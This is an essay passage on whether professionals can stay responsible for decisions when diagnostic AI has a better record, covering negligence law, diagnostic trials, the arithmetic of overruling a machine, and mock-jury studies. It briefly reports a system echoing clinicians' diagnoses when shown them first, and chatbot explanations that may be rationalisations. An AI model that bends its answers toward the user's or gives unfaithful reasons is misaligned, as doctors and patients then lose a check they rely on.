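# Expert Authority and Performance Authority: Whether People Can Stay Responsible for Decisions That Machines Judge Better

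## Two grounds of authority, and what a signature commits a person to

Doctors, lawyers, auditors and judges answer for their decisions and usually mark this with a signature. A qualified person who signs a report or an order is telling others that the conclusion is hers and that she will take questions about it. The law attaches duties to signing on the assumption that the signer knows the matter at least as well as anyone else involved. That assumption is no longer true for a growing number of narrow tasks, because software gets the answer right more often than the signer does, but in most places the law still requires the person's signature.

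A radiologist at a breast-screening clinic looks at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and sees nothing unusual. The clinic's software gives the same image a high score for suspected cancer and shades a small patch of it. She looks at the patch again and still sees ordinary tissue. But she knows that on past images the software has found more cancers than she has, with fewer false alarms, so she writes "suspicious, recall for further tests" and signs. This case is invented but plausible. *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence*, an article in the English barristers' magazine *Counsel*, raises the possibility that software could find worrying patterns in breast images that most radiologists would pass as normal.

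The radiologist and the software each have a claim to be followed, on different grounds. The radiologist has *expert authority*, which rests on her training, licence and ability to give reasons. The software has *performance authority*, which rests only on a measured record of being right more often. Both labels are descriptive, and neither implies that its holder ought to win a disagreement. Either ground can make a person or machine an epistemic authority for you, meaning one better placed than you to know the truth in some field, so that you have reason to believe its answers. The radiologist deferred when she adopted the score because of where it came from, without weighing any reasons for it.

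In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, Lords Hamblen and Burrows (2023) of the UK Supreme Court describe how a Scottish cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, helped colleagues interpret an ultrasound scan on 3 April 2012. The patient had fluid around his heart. The sonographer's report mentioned some collapse of a heart chamber without specifying which one, so she examined the scan herself and found a slight, brief collapse of the right atrium and no other sign that the fluid was pressing on the heart. Then she went to the ward to see whether the patient's condition fitted her reading. Her note listed what she found, such as low pressure in the neck veins and no swelling, and what she inferred from it. Another cardiologist could dispute any of those findings or inferences, whereas the screening radiologist has no comparable reasoning to offer for the software's score.

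For a long time people had little need to tell the two grounds apart. Claudia Haupt's *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019) starts from the gap in knowledge between professional and client. People want a doctor's or a lawyer's advice because they lack the knowledge behind it, which also makes it hard for them to judge whether the advice is good. So the law supplies substitutes for checking. The state licenses people before they may practise, which gives clients a signal of competence. Fiduciary duties require the professional to be loyal to the client and careful of the client's interests. A professional whose advice falls below the profession's standard may face a malpractice suit or disciplinary proceedings. Patients could get by without seeing a doctor's error rate, because the person with the training and the reasons was also, as far as anybody could tell, the person most likely to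 be right.

Software with a measured error rate and no licence breaks that pairing, and some of the substitutes apply to it better than others. In a companion article, *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, Haupt argues that the state could license a system much as it licenses a person. Discipline transfers badly, because the threat of sanctions can change how a doctor behaves but is unlikely to affect a program. Overall, she thinks the existing rules work fairly well as long as a licensed human supervises the software, so much depends on the supervisor. Haupt concludes that a properly licensed physician who is illiterate about technology is not qualified to supervise. The screening radiologist is a harder case, because she may understand the software well in general and still have no way to tell whether it is right about this patient.

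### Negligence and the standard of care

English judges take a broad view of what doctors are responsible for when they report on a scan. In *KJY v University College Hospital*, a hospital had X-rayed a child to look for malrotation, an abnormal position of the bowel, and the dispute concerned signs of a hip disorder in the same images. According to *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS, the court rejected an expert witness's suggestion that the radiologist need not have reviewed the whole image. Whoever reports on a scan is responsible for what is visible in it, including things nobody asked about. Using software does not reduce that responsibility, and the radiologist's sign-off, her formal approval, legally makes the software's recommendation her own decision.

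A person can answer for a decision without guaranteeing that it is right. Most claims over bad professional decisions fall under the law of negligence. A patient who sues, for example, must prove each of three elements on the balance of probabilities: the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, fell short of the standard of care, and thereby caused foreseeable harm. The standard of care is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent member of the profession.

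Two English cases set the standard for doctors. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions, and the hospital won. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), a doctor failed to come when a nurse called her to a two-year-old with breathing trouble. The claim depended on whether a competent doctor who had come would have had to put a tube into his airway, and the experts disagreed. The House of Lords found that the opinion against intubation had a logical basis, so the claim failed, but it also held that a court may reject professional opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. Hamblen and Burrows describe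 this as something for "a rare case". When advising patients about the risks of a treatment, however, a doctor must take reasonable care to disclose any material risk, whatever her colleagues usually disclose.

Dr Labinjoh's patient, Neil McCulloch, died four days after her visit, aged 39. His family argued that she should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. At trial, one expert said that doctors usually prescribe them to reduce the fluid, even when the patient has no pain. Another saw no benefit in them for a patient without pain, and some risk for a man with a history of stomach trouble. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable, so this part of the claim failed without his having to decide which expert was right. The Supreme Court dismissed the family's appeal.

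This makes *Bolam* an awkward fit for performance authority. A measured record shows only how often each party is right, whereas a court applying *Bolam* looks at what responsible practitioners do and whether their reasons are coherent. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a doctor does not breach her duty merely by declining to follow a machine that outperforms the average doctor. One of her reasons is that doctors differ a great deal in skill, so a system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor on a particular kind of patient. Berz would recognise a duty to use a tool only once regulators had also approved it, a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance for England's health service) had endorsed it, and doctors had enough information to judge its limits.

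The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce seems less patient than Berz, though the difference is probably smaller than it looks. The taskforce is a group of lawyers, supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, that tries to settle how English law applies to new technology. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports that it published a statement on liability for harm from AI on 7 July 2026. A summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* (2026), lists among the statement's examples of possible negligence a radiologist who does not use a highly effective cancer-detection system that was available at a reasonable cost. In a passage quoted by the legal news site Legal Futures, the taskforce says that a court would judge the failure by professional guidance and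 expert evidence, which is much the same material that Berz has in mind. The statement is not binding and few cases about AI have reached the courts, though English judges have adopted earlier statements by the same group.

Because the legal standard depends on what professionals do, it changes when their practice changes. If most radiologists come to sign whatever the software returns, signing without checking becomes what a responsible body of radiologists does. A court could then reject the practice only by finding that it fails the *Bolitho* requirement of logic.

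### Four things "responsible" can mean

Berz describes a case in which a tool for the early detection of neurological tumours fails to flag a tumour in a patient's brain. The doctor orders no further tests, and by the time anyone finds the tumour, the harm is irreversible. The question "Is the doctor responsible?" combines four separate questions.

She may have *caused* the outcome, in the sense that the patient would have been treated earlier if she had acted differently. The tool's miss is also a cause. She may also be *accountable*, meaning she has to explain the decision to others and face consequences for it. Whether she deserves *blame* depends on whether she did anything a careful doctor would not have done. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate the patient, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy.

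The answers soon differ in practice. Suppose the doctor had good grounds for trusting the tool. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an analysis for clinical negligence lawyers, treats this as the difficult scenario because the defence will argue that reasonable reliance on a wrong output is no breach of duty, and that the claim therefore fails. If that argument succeeds, the doctor helped cause the harm and still has to explain herself, but she is not to blame and owes nothing. If she was careless, her employer usually pays, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. The hospital trust also owes patients a duty that it cannot hand to anyone else. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026), a summary by a lawyer who sat on the taskforce's expert group, takes this to mean that a trust cannot escape liability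 by showing that an outside developer was at fault for the defect.

The law is less clear when nobody was at fault and a well-tested tool makes one of the errors expected from its record. A negligence claim requires that somebody breached a duty. A patient could try product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. But the British statute dates from 1987 and covers goods. On Clyde & Co's reading, a scanner with built-in AI may well count as a product, while a chatbot probably does not. So a patient can be seriously harmed by an identifiable error without anyone being liable to pay compensation.

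Accountability is the hardest part for a signer to pass on, and this puts the screening radiologist in real difficulty. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who use AI chatbots to record why they chose the tool, how they applied its output to the particular patient, and why they agreed with it. The only reason she could honestly give for agreeing is that the software has a better record than she does. Saying nothing is also risky. Berz points to English cases in which judges treated gaps in the evidence as a reason to doubt the party that should have kept the records, and argues that the same could happen to a hospital that cannot show how its staff weighed an AI output.

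### Why a signer may be unable to check

Independent verification means checking a recommendation without having to trust the system that produced it. Three different obstacles can prevent this, and removing one does little to remove the others.

The system's reasoning may be hidden. Developers build many diagnostic systems by fitting a model to a vast number of past cases, and the result contains no chain of argument that a doctor could read. Some tools produce a partial substitute afterwards, such as a saliency map, which shades the regions of an image that most influenced the result, or a simpler model that approximates the complex one around a single prediction. These can be useful, but a doctor who inspects them has not inspected the reasoning itself, and the radiologist learned nothing from her shaded patch.

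In other cases, people don't have time to check all the machine's work. Another of the taskforce's examples, which Browne Jacobson also report, is an auditor whose client has too many similar transactions for anyone to review one by one. The auditor may be negligent for *not* using AI to look for anomalies and fraud. Any single transaction might be easy to check, but the volume that makes the software necessary also prevents the auditor from checking all its work by hand.

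Or the signer may lack the skill, like Haupt's technology-illiterate physician. This would be a weak legal defence. According to Clyde & Co, a professional's poor understanding of a tool tends to support the argument that she could not have used it with reasonable care.

More training would help that physician, and more staff would help the auditor a little, but neither would let the radiologist follow the software's reasoning. The taskforce, in Whittaker's summary, treats opaque reasoning as part of what makes something AI, and also warns that professionals may be negligent if they fail to test or validate outputs effectively. These positions are consistent only if professionals can validate outputs without following the system's reasoning.

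### Checking an answer and checking a record

A doctor checks an *answer* by looking for evidence about the patient that does not come from the software, such as a physical examination, a blood test or another kind of scan. She or someone else checks a *record* by finding out how often the system has been right, on which patients, and compared with what. Berz similarly distinguishes, in her terms, "pre-deployment transparency", the information doctors need before a hospital adopts a tool, from "post-deployment interpretability", the help they need to interpret a single output.

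A good record is weaker evidence that a single answer is right than people tend to think. Berz gives the standard example, in which 1 per cent of the women who come for screening have breast cancer, and a test detects 90 per cent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9 per cent of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, the test flags 9 of the 10 who have cancer and about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. A woman with a positive result therefore has roughly a 9 in 98 chance of having cancer, about 9 per cent, although a doctor may well put it at 90. The arithmetic is the same for a human reader with the same error rates. To judge how likely a flagged woman is to have cancer, the radiologist needs to know both the record and the rate of disease among the women she sees.

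The system's record may also come from patients unlike the one being diagnosed. Berz worries that people underrepresented in the training data, such as members of racial minorities and patients with rare conditions, could fare worse under a system that improves results on average. A radiologist cannot detect this from a single image, so regulators, hospitals and bodies like NICE have to test the system on enough patients of each kind. Berz therefore wants to shift part of the burden of justification from the individual doctor to the institutions that approve and recommend these tools.

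One might object that doctors already work this way with drugs. A physician relies on trials whose details she may not know, often without knowing why the drug works, and nobody thinks her signature is a sham. Berz replies that drug regulators apply clear standards of safety and efficacy, while the current approval process for medical AI gives no comparable assurance. That seems right as of 2026, but better testing would resolve this concern. Her other argument is that a professional must be able to give reasons for the decision about this particular patient, which no amount of testing would address. The real disagreement is over whether it is reason enough that the record is very good and covers patients like this one.

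In the screening clinic, how much that disagreement matters depends on which way the software errs. The radiologist signed for a recall, so further tests will independently check the answer within weeks. If the software had returned a low score and she had signed "normal" because of it, there would be no further tests, and as with the brain tumour, the first independent check might be the patient's symptoms.

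## Diagnosis: doctors working with a more accurate machine

The screening radiologist signed for a recall because the software had a better record than she did. Researchers can measure whether such deference makes sense by comparing how often doctors are right alone, how often the software is right alone, and how often the two are right together. The doctor's judgment adds something if the pair does better than the software alone. If the pair does worse, patients would on average have been better off had the doctor just followed the software.

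### Two early comparisons

Most of the recent trials concern large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer questions in writing. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American doctors in general specialties at the end of 2023, about half still in training. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. All could use ordinary reference sources such as Google, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

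The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, and the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. Goh and colleagues also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, and its median score was 92 per cent, so access to GPT-4 hardly helped the doctors even though it did much better than they did.

The study used only six cases, and the estimate of GPT-4's lead over the unaided doctors ranged from 2 to 30 points. The researchers refined their instructions to GPT-4 in advance, whereas the doctors typed whatever they thought of, and more than half of them used such chatbots less than once a month. The scoring gave points for listing findings as well as for the diagnosis, so a thorough writer could score higher without diagnosing more cases correctly.

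Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tried to follow the way a diagnosis unfolds more closely in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model holds the full case file and releases only the findings requested. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom keeps a ranked list of diagnoses while another looks for evidence against the leading one. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 80 per cent of cases correctly in a low-cost configuration and 85.5 per cent in its most accurate one. Twenty-one British and American doctors averaged 20 per cent, and the best reached 41 per cent.

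The gap is weaker evidence about ordinary doctors than it seems. All 21 were generalists, who in practice would have referred many of these patients to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines and other outside resources because the published answers were online. Every patient in the set was ill, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in a healthy person. In screening, that rate determines how far a positive result can be trusted. The study also had no group of doctors working with MAI-DxO, so it does not show how well a doctor and the system would perform together.

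### Doctors and machines together in 2026

One explanation for the result in Goh and colleagues' trial is that the doctors had a chatbot open in another window but no good way of working with it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system designed for doctors to work with. The clinician and the system each assessed the case, and the system then wrote a synthesis of the two opinions. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the system's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. Everett and colleagues report accuracy of 85 per cent when clinicians saw the system's opinion first and 82 per cent when they saw it afterwards, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians with conventional resources.

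So design does seem to matter, and doctors can gain a good deal from a better machine. But neither arrangement was shown to be better than the AI alone, as Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in their review of this literature in *AI Consilium*. They describe a similar outcome in an earlier trial on managing patients' care, where doctors with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than doctors without it, but did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. They also report that in meta-analyses from 2026, clinicians with a language model on average outperform clinicians without one on several measures, though the size of the benefit varies widely and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

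The order of opinions also affected the system's answers in Everett's trial. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later analysis of 58 of the cases. The system's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it answered second, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first, even though the researchers had told it to reason independently. A doctor who is reassured by a machine's agreement should therefore find out whether it had been given her answer, because if it had, the agreement is not independent verification.

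*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of the 2026 studies for a doctor who has to sign off on a decision. The researchers built CORA, a system that looks up medical texts, answers a question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the cited passages supported the answer, and could then change their own. Across 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. CORA was right in 87.5 per cent of the same decisions, as calculated from the published counts. The doctors corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

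Some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time, since no comparison group reconsidered without CORA. But the machine did best, the pair came second and the doctor alone did worst, as in the other trials where researchers measured all three and found a difference. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that the same order may soon hold for care as a whole. In a passage quoted by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, they write that the prospect of AI alone outdoing doctor-controlled hybrids at five cognitive tasks is "unsettling but seems probable".

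At least one study, however, found that combining humans with AI improved accuracy. Zöller and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited by Berz, analysed over 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined humans and AI were more accurate than humans alone or AI alone, because people and programs tended to make different mistakes. This shows that doctors know things the machines do not, but not that an individual doctor with the final say can tell when she knows better, as she is usually expected to do when she signs off on a diagnosis.

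All of these tests use written cases, in which someone else has already examined the patient and decided what to record. A model can be good at diagnosing from such a record and poor at the steps that come before it. Bokov and colleagues cite work by Hager and co-authors on 2,400 real hospital cases. It covered gathering information, interpreting laboratory results and following treatment guidelines, as well as diagnosis. Strong diagnostic accuracy did not guarantee adequate performance on the other tasks.

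There is still little evidence from working clinics. Dose of AI's newsletter *The Proof Problem* (2026) covers a study in which AI apparently outperformed doctors at diagnosis using the charts of real emergency patients. Such charts are a better test than teaching cases, though someone still had to examine the patients and fill them in. OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning* reports researchers' warning that a model may name the right disease but also recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. The researchers want prospective trials in real care settings before anyone deploys such systems.

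The trials are also too small to settle whether doctors improve on the machine. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomised trial that recruited Chinese doctors through social media and planned for 35 per group, enough to detect a difference of 16 percentage points. A trial of that size would probably miss an improvement of two or three points over the machine, which would still be worth having.

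### When overruling the machine helps

Suppose a doctor and a machine each give a yes-or-no answer in the same 1,000 cases. Both are right in 700, only the machine is right in 200, only the doctor is right in 50, and neither is right in 50. The machine is right 900 times in all and the doctor 750 times. They disagree in 250 cases, and the machine is right in 200 of those, or 80 per cent. In the 50 cases where neither is right, they give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

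A doctor who always follows the machine gets 900 cases right. She gains a case each time she correctly overrules it and loses one each time she wrongly does. If she overrules it *k* times and is right in *c* of them, her total is 900 + 2*c* − *k*, so she does better than the machine only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Overruling it in 50 disagreements chosen at random would give about 10 gains and 40 losses, for a total of 870. If she chose 50 disagreements in which she was right every time, she would reach 950.

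The invented numbers turn out to be close to the real ones in the dermatology study, whose published counts allow the same breakdown.

| | Invented example | Dermatology study |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 473 |
| Only the machine right | 200 | 171 |
| Only the doctor right | 50 | 48 |
| Neither right | 50 | 44 |
| Total | 1,000 | 736 |

In 219 of the dermatology decisions, either the doctor or CORA was right, but not both. The doctors stuck with their own answer in 92 of these and were right in 31, about a third. That is better than the 22 per cent they would have got by picking disagreements at random, but well short of half. If the doctor in the invented example overruled the machine 100 times with the same success rate, she would get about 868 cases right, many more than the 750 she gets alone but still fewer than the machine.

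Counting cases like this treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose missing a cancer is nine times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Then a doctor who overrules "normal" results does more good than harm if she is right more than one time in ten, because one cancer found makes up for nine needless recalls. To justify overruling "suspicious" results, she has to be right more than nine times in ten. So a hospital could reasonably let radiologists add recalls on a hunch but require strong evidence before they cancel one.

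If the two possible errors are equally harmful, though, she needs to find the disagreements in which she is probably right. Before she knows anything else about a case, the odds are 4 to 1 in the machine's favour. To reverse them, she needs a feature that is more than four times as common among the disagreements where she is right as among those where the machine is. Suppose she can see a scar from earlier surgery, which the software has no record of, in 30 of the 50 cases where only she is right and in 20 of the 200 where only the machine is. Those proportions are 60 per cent and 10 per cent, so the scar is six times as common when she is right. If she overrules the machine only in the 50 disagreements where the patient has a scar, she is right in 30 of them, and the total number of correct diagnoses rises to 910.

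Citations looked like a promising guide to when doctors should overrule CORA. It was much more often right when the doctors judged that a cited passage supported its answer. Yet the lack of a supporting citation was not a good enough reason to overrule it. By Chanda and colleagues' counts, CORA was still right in 50 of the 75 disagreements without one. Doctors saw no supporting citation in 52 per cent of the cases where only they were right and in 29 per cent of those where only CORA was. The first figure is about 1.8 times the second, and it would have had to be more than 3.6 times as large for overruling CORA in such cases to be right more often than wrong.

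Citations may also have misled some doctors. In 23 cases, the doctor started with the right answer but thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one, and in 15 of them the doctor gave up the right answer. When doctors started with the right answer and saw no citation supporting CORA's wrong one, they gave up the right answer in only 2 of 25 cases. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, so the citations may not have caused the difference. Still, a cited passage about the right disease can look like proof of an answer that it doesn't establish.

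A colleague's opinion helps less than one might expect. If a second doctor is right three times out of four and makes her mistakes independently, her agreement triples the odds that the first doctor is right, from 1:4 to 3:4, so the machine is still more likely to be right. Real colleagues have similar training and tend to find the same cases hard, so the true gain is probably smaller. A specialist's opinion, or a test the machine had no access to, could change the odds much more.

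The information most useful to a doctor comes mostly from other cases: how the machine performs on this type of patient, how often it is right when it reports this level of confidence, and how her own past disagreements with it turned out. To give her this, a hospital has to log the disagreements, follow the patients until the correct diagnosis is known, and report the results to her. Otherwise, a doctor who occasionally overrules the machine can't know whether she is right more than half the time when she does.

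The doctor will need the information more as the machines improve. The doctors in the dermatology study used a version of CORA built on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers. A version built on OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 93.0 per cent on the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew the ones in the study. With a more accurate machine, there are fewer disagreements in which the doctor is right, and she needs stronger evidence to identify each one.

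### Whether a better record should replace one's own judgment

Before this problem had much to do with software, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that when an authority is reliably better than you at finding the truth, its verdict should *replace* your own reasons rather than be added to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this idea to software under the name "AI Preemptionism". The main argument for it is that if you weigh your own view against that of a source with a better track record, you will sometimes keep your own view when the source was right, which lowers your accuracy. In the invented example, this is how the doctor who weighs both views ends up with 868.

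The argument works only if software can have epistemic authority. Lange cites Rico Hauswald, who holds that anything in a better position to supply reliable knowledge can be an authority, even if it has no beliefs of its own. Lange agrees that some systems could qualify but thinks few current ones do, and he rejects the replacement view even for those.

One of his reasons is that an authority can overlook something the user knows, and an impressive record makes people more likely to assume that a system has taken everything into account. He also points out that a human expert who is out of her depth tends to hesitate or contradict herself, whereas many systems give no such sign. And an opaque system gives no reasons for its score, so a doctor who drops her own reasoning to follow it is left with no reasoning about the patient.

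Lange therefore treats the machine's output as a strong reason to weigh with the others. The doctor defers by default, but she withholds or reconsiders her deference when the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when she has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange hopes that watching for these situations will also keep doctors from losing their skills.

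In practice the two views are closer than they sound. The replacement view covers only recognised authorities within their field, so its defenders can also stop deferring when a system is used outside its field or proves to be biased. They can't easily accept the doctor's own extra evidence, though, and the scar in the invented example shows that ignoring it can reduce accuracy. Lange seems to be right about that. But his condition is too easy to meet. A doctor who disagrees with a machine nearly always has some reason that the machine's judgment may not reflect, and in the example she would still be wrong in four disagreements out of five. The evidence has to be of a kind that is usually decisive, and finding out which kinds are depends more on measurement than on reflection.

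In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario and co-authors object to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that predictive accuracy can make a system an expert. They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack, so people have no obligation to rely on a system merely because it is highly accurate. But when a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, they say, the two form a hybrid that can be both an expert and an authority, and the hybrid is what others should trust.

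They may well be right about the word "expert", but performance authority does not depend on it. The doctor who always follows the machine gets 900 cases right whether or not the machine understands anything, just as a nurse can rely on a thermometer. Their argument is stronger for cases that the machine's track record doesn't cover, since somebody who understands a disease has a chance of noticing that a patient is unusual. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and GPT-4 alone scored 92, so the hybrid of doctor and machine was not a better authority than the machine. Much depends on what counts as "successfully", and the obvious test, as for any other authority, is whether the hybrid is right more often.

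### A legal duty to use the better machine

In 2019, Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predicted that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law "will require the use of the superior technology" in some areas of diagnosis (quoted in Berz).

Negligence law could lead fairly directly to that result. Courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of a harm against the burden of preventing it. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in which a person is careless if she omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*. English courts balance much the same things without using the formula. In the invented example, the machine makes 150 fewer mistakes than the doctor, and once a hospital has installed it, running it on one more patient costs little. English law also has a loose precedent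 in *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999). As Berz describes the case, the court was willing to scrutinise a failure to use available diagnostic technology, and a small chance of serious harm was enough to make the decision not to refer the patient illogical.

Berz denies that a better average record is enough to create a duty, and thinks the balancing exercise cannot be completed here because it requires an estimate of the risk to this patient. A doctor who knows nothing about a system's data or limits cannot provide one. A claimant would also have to show that the machine's superiority was decisive for this patient and this doctor, which Berz thinks will rarely be possible.

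Under Berz's two-stage transparency framework, doctors should learn before adoption what a system is for, where its data came from and where it performs badly. Her example of a single output that is hard to interpret is a screen that shows "malignancy risk: 0.72". She would have the screen also show the features behind the estimate, such as a lesion's size and growth rate, along with the range of uncertainty and whether the patient falls outside the training data.

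If a system meets Berz's conditions of approval, endorsement and adequate information, a doctor who did not use it would have to explain why. She could say that the system was unavailable, that the patient lay outside its intended scope or that the patient had refused, but unease would not be enough. She would have a duty to *follow* a particular output only if she could also interpret it.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau's argument requires a machine that is "demonstrably" superior, and the testing that Berz asks for is presumably how anyone would demonstrate it. Their real disagreement is over a system that has passed every test but that nobody can interpret. The doctor should follow such a system according to the track-record argument, but Berz would let her keep her discretion.

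The evidence so far gives little reason to think that interpretability helps doctors pick the right cases to overrule. CORA's citations moved the odds too little and sometimes misled. Bokov and colleagues mention a randomised study by Jabbour and co-authors in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Berz accepts that such aids can overwhelm doctors. On the screen she imagines, the warning that a patient falls outside the training data has the best chance of helping, but it gives information about the record, not the machine's reasoning. Her argument that a doctor owes the patient a reason still stands, although a patient might prefer the better odds.

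Berz also limits her framework to systems that find patterns in medical data and excludes generative models. It therefore doesn't cover her opening example of a superior machine, MAI-DxO, which runs on generative models. Extending the framework to them would be hard because, although a chatbot readily generates clinical explanations for its answers, Bokov and colleagues note that these may be rationalisations that leave out what actually produced the answer.

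### Patients unlike those in the validation data

Both legal positions are harder to defend when the patient is unlike the people on whom the developers tested the machine. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a group that the testing barely included, and that the totals are the same as before.

| | Both right | Only the machine | Only the doctor | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 patients like those tested | 655 | 190 | 20 | 35 |
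| 100 patients unlike those tested | 45 | 10 | 30 | 15 |

The machine is right for 94 per cent of the large group and 55 per cent of the small one, while the doctor is right for 75 per cent of each. If she always follows the machine, she gets 900 cases right, but the small group does worse than it would with her alone. If she follows the machine for the large group and her own judgment for the small one, she gets 920 right.

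A duty based on average superiority would require the 900. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau's prediction avoids this result if courts ask whether the machine is demonstrably superior for patients like this one, because then no duty arises for the small group. Berz reaches the same answer because she accepts evidence of a mismatch with the doctor's patients as one reason for departing from a recommended system. She adds that if the poor performance is known, the doctor may also have to tell the patient about it as a material risk.

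But the table assumes that somebody has tested the machine on the smaller group. More often nobody has, and then Berz's position is harder to apply. She suggests that a doctor may be negligent in relying on a system that nobody has validated for the patient's group. She also suggests that the doctor may not have to tell the patient this, because the duty to disclose depends on a known risk and not on abstract uncertainty. Both statements fit the case law she cites, but together they could leave a patient unaware of a gap in the evidence that was serious enough to make her doctor negligent.

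A lack of evidence about the machine doesn't show that the doctor is any better. Doctors also have less experience with rare conditions. If the doctor in the table were right for only 40 of the 100 unusual patients, overruling the machine would make their care worse, and neither she nor the hospital would have the figures to show it. Lange's advice not to defer to a system outside its validated field allows her to stop relying on the machine, but it doesn't give her a reason to rely on her own judgment.

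The doctor can look for evidence that doesn't depend on her own judgment or the machine's. Berz thinks a doctor may have a duty to investigate further when the consequences are grave and the machine's reasoning is opaque. If an examination or laboratory result independently confirms the machine's output, Berz considers it reasonable to rely on that output. For an unusual patient, this is better than choosing between two untested opinions, if a further test exists and there is time to do it.

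## Mock juries: radiologists who overrule an AI warning

A doctor who overrules the software also takes a legal risk. If the software was right, the patient's lawyer can tell the court that the doctor dismissed a warning. Juries of ordinary people commonly decide American malpractice trials, but few real cases have yet shown how they respond to this argument, so researchers have tested it on mock juries.

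### The same mistake with and without a warning

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist in Brown University's radiology department, and his colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked members of the public to act as jurors in one of two lawsuits. 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about a radiologist who had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died.

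The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case. One version didn't mention AI. In two versions the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two it had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed. One version in each pair also gave an error rate for the AI. The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in all five.

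In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided against the radiologist when there was no AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The figure was 50.0 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9 per cent when the AI had flagged it. In the cancer case, about 65 per cent sided against the radiologist when the AI had also missed the tumour and 78.7 per cent when the AI had flagged it. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, published by Axios in November 2026, reported the 72.9 and 78.7 per cent figures as news, but they date from 2025.

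Each version of the brain-bleed case had only about 130 mock jurors, so the 6-point difference between no AI and an AI that also missed the bleed could easily be chance. The 17-point difference between no AI and an AI that flagged the bleed is much harder to explain by chance. The radiologist therefore got little protection, if any, from an AI that agreed with her, but overruling its warning did real damage to her case. Bernstein calls this damage an "AI penalty".

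### What an error rate tells a juror

The experiment uses two error rates. The *false omission rate* is the share of scans the software passes as normal that contain the abnormality. The *false discovery rate* is the share of scans it flags that don't contain it.

Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a brain bleed. The software flags 16 scans, including 8 of the 10 with a bleed, so half of its warnings are false and its false discovery rate is 50 per cent. It passes the other 84 scans as normal, but 2 of those patients have a bleed, so its false omission rate is 2 in 84, or about 2.4 per cent. In the earlier breast-screening example, where the disease was rarer, the false discovery rate was about 91 per cent.

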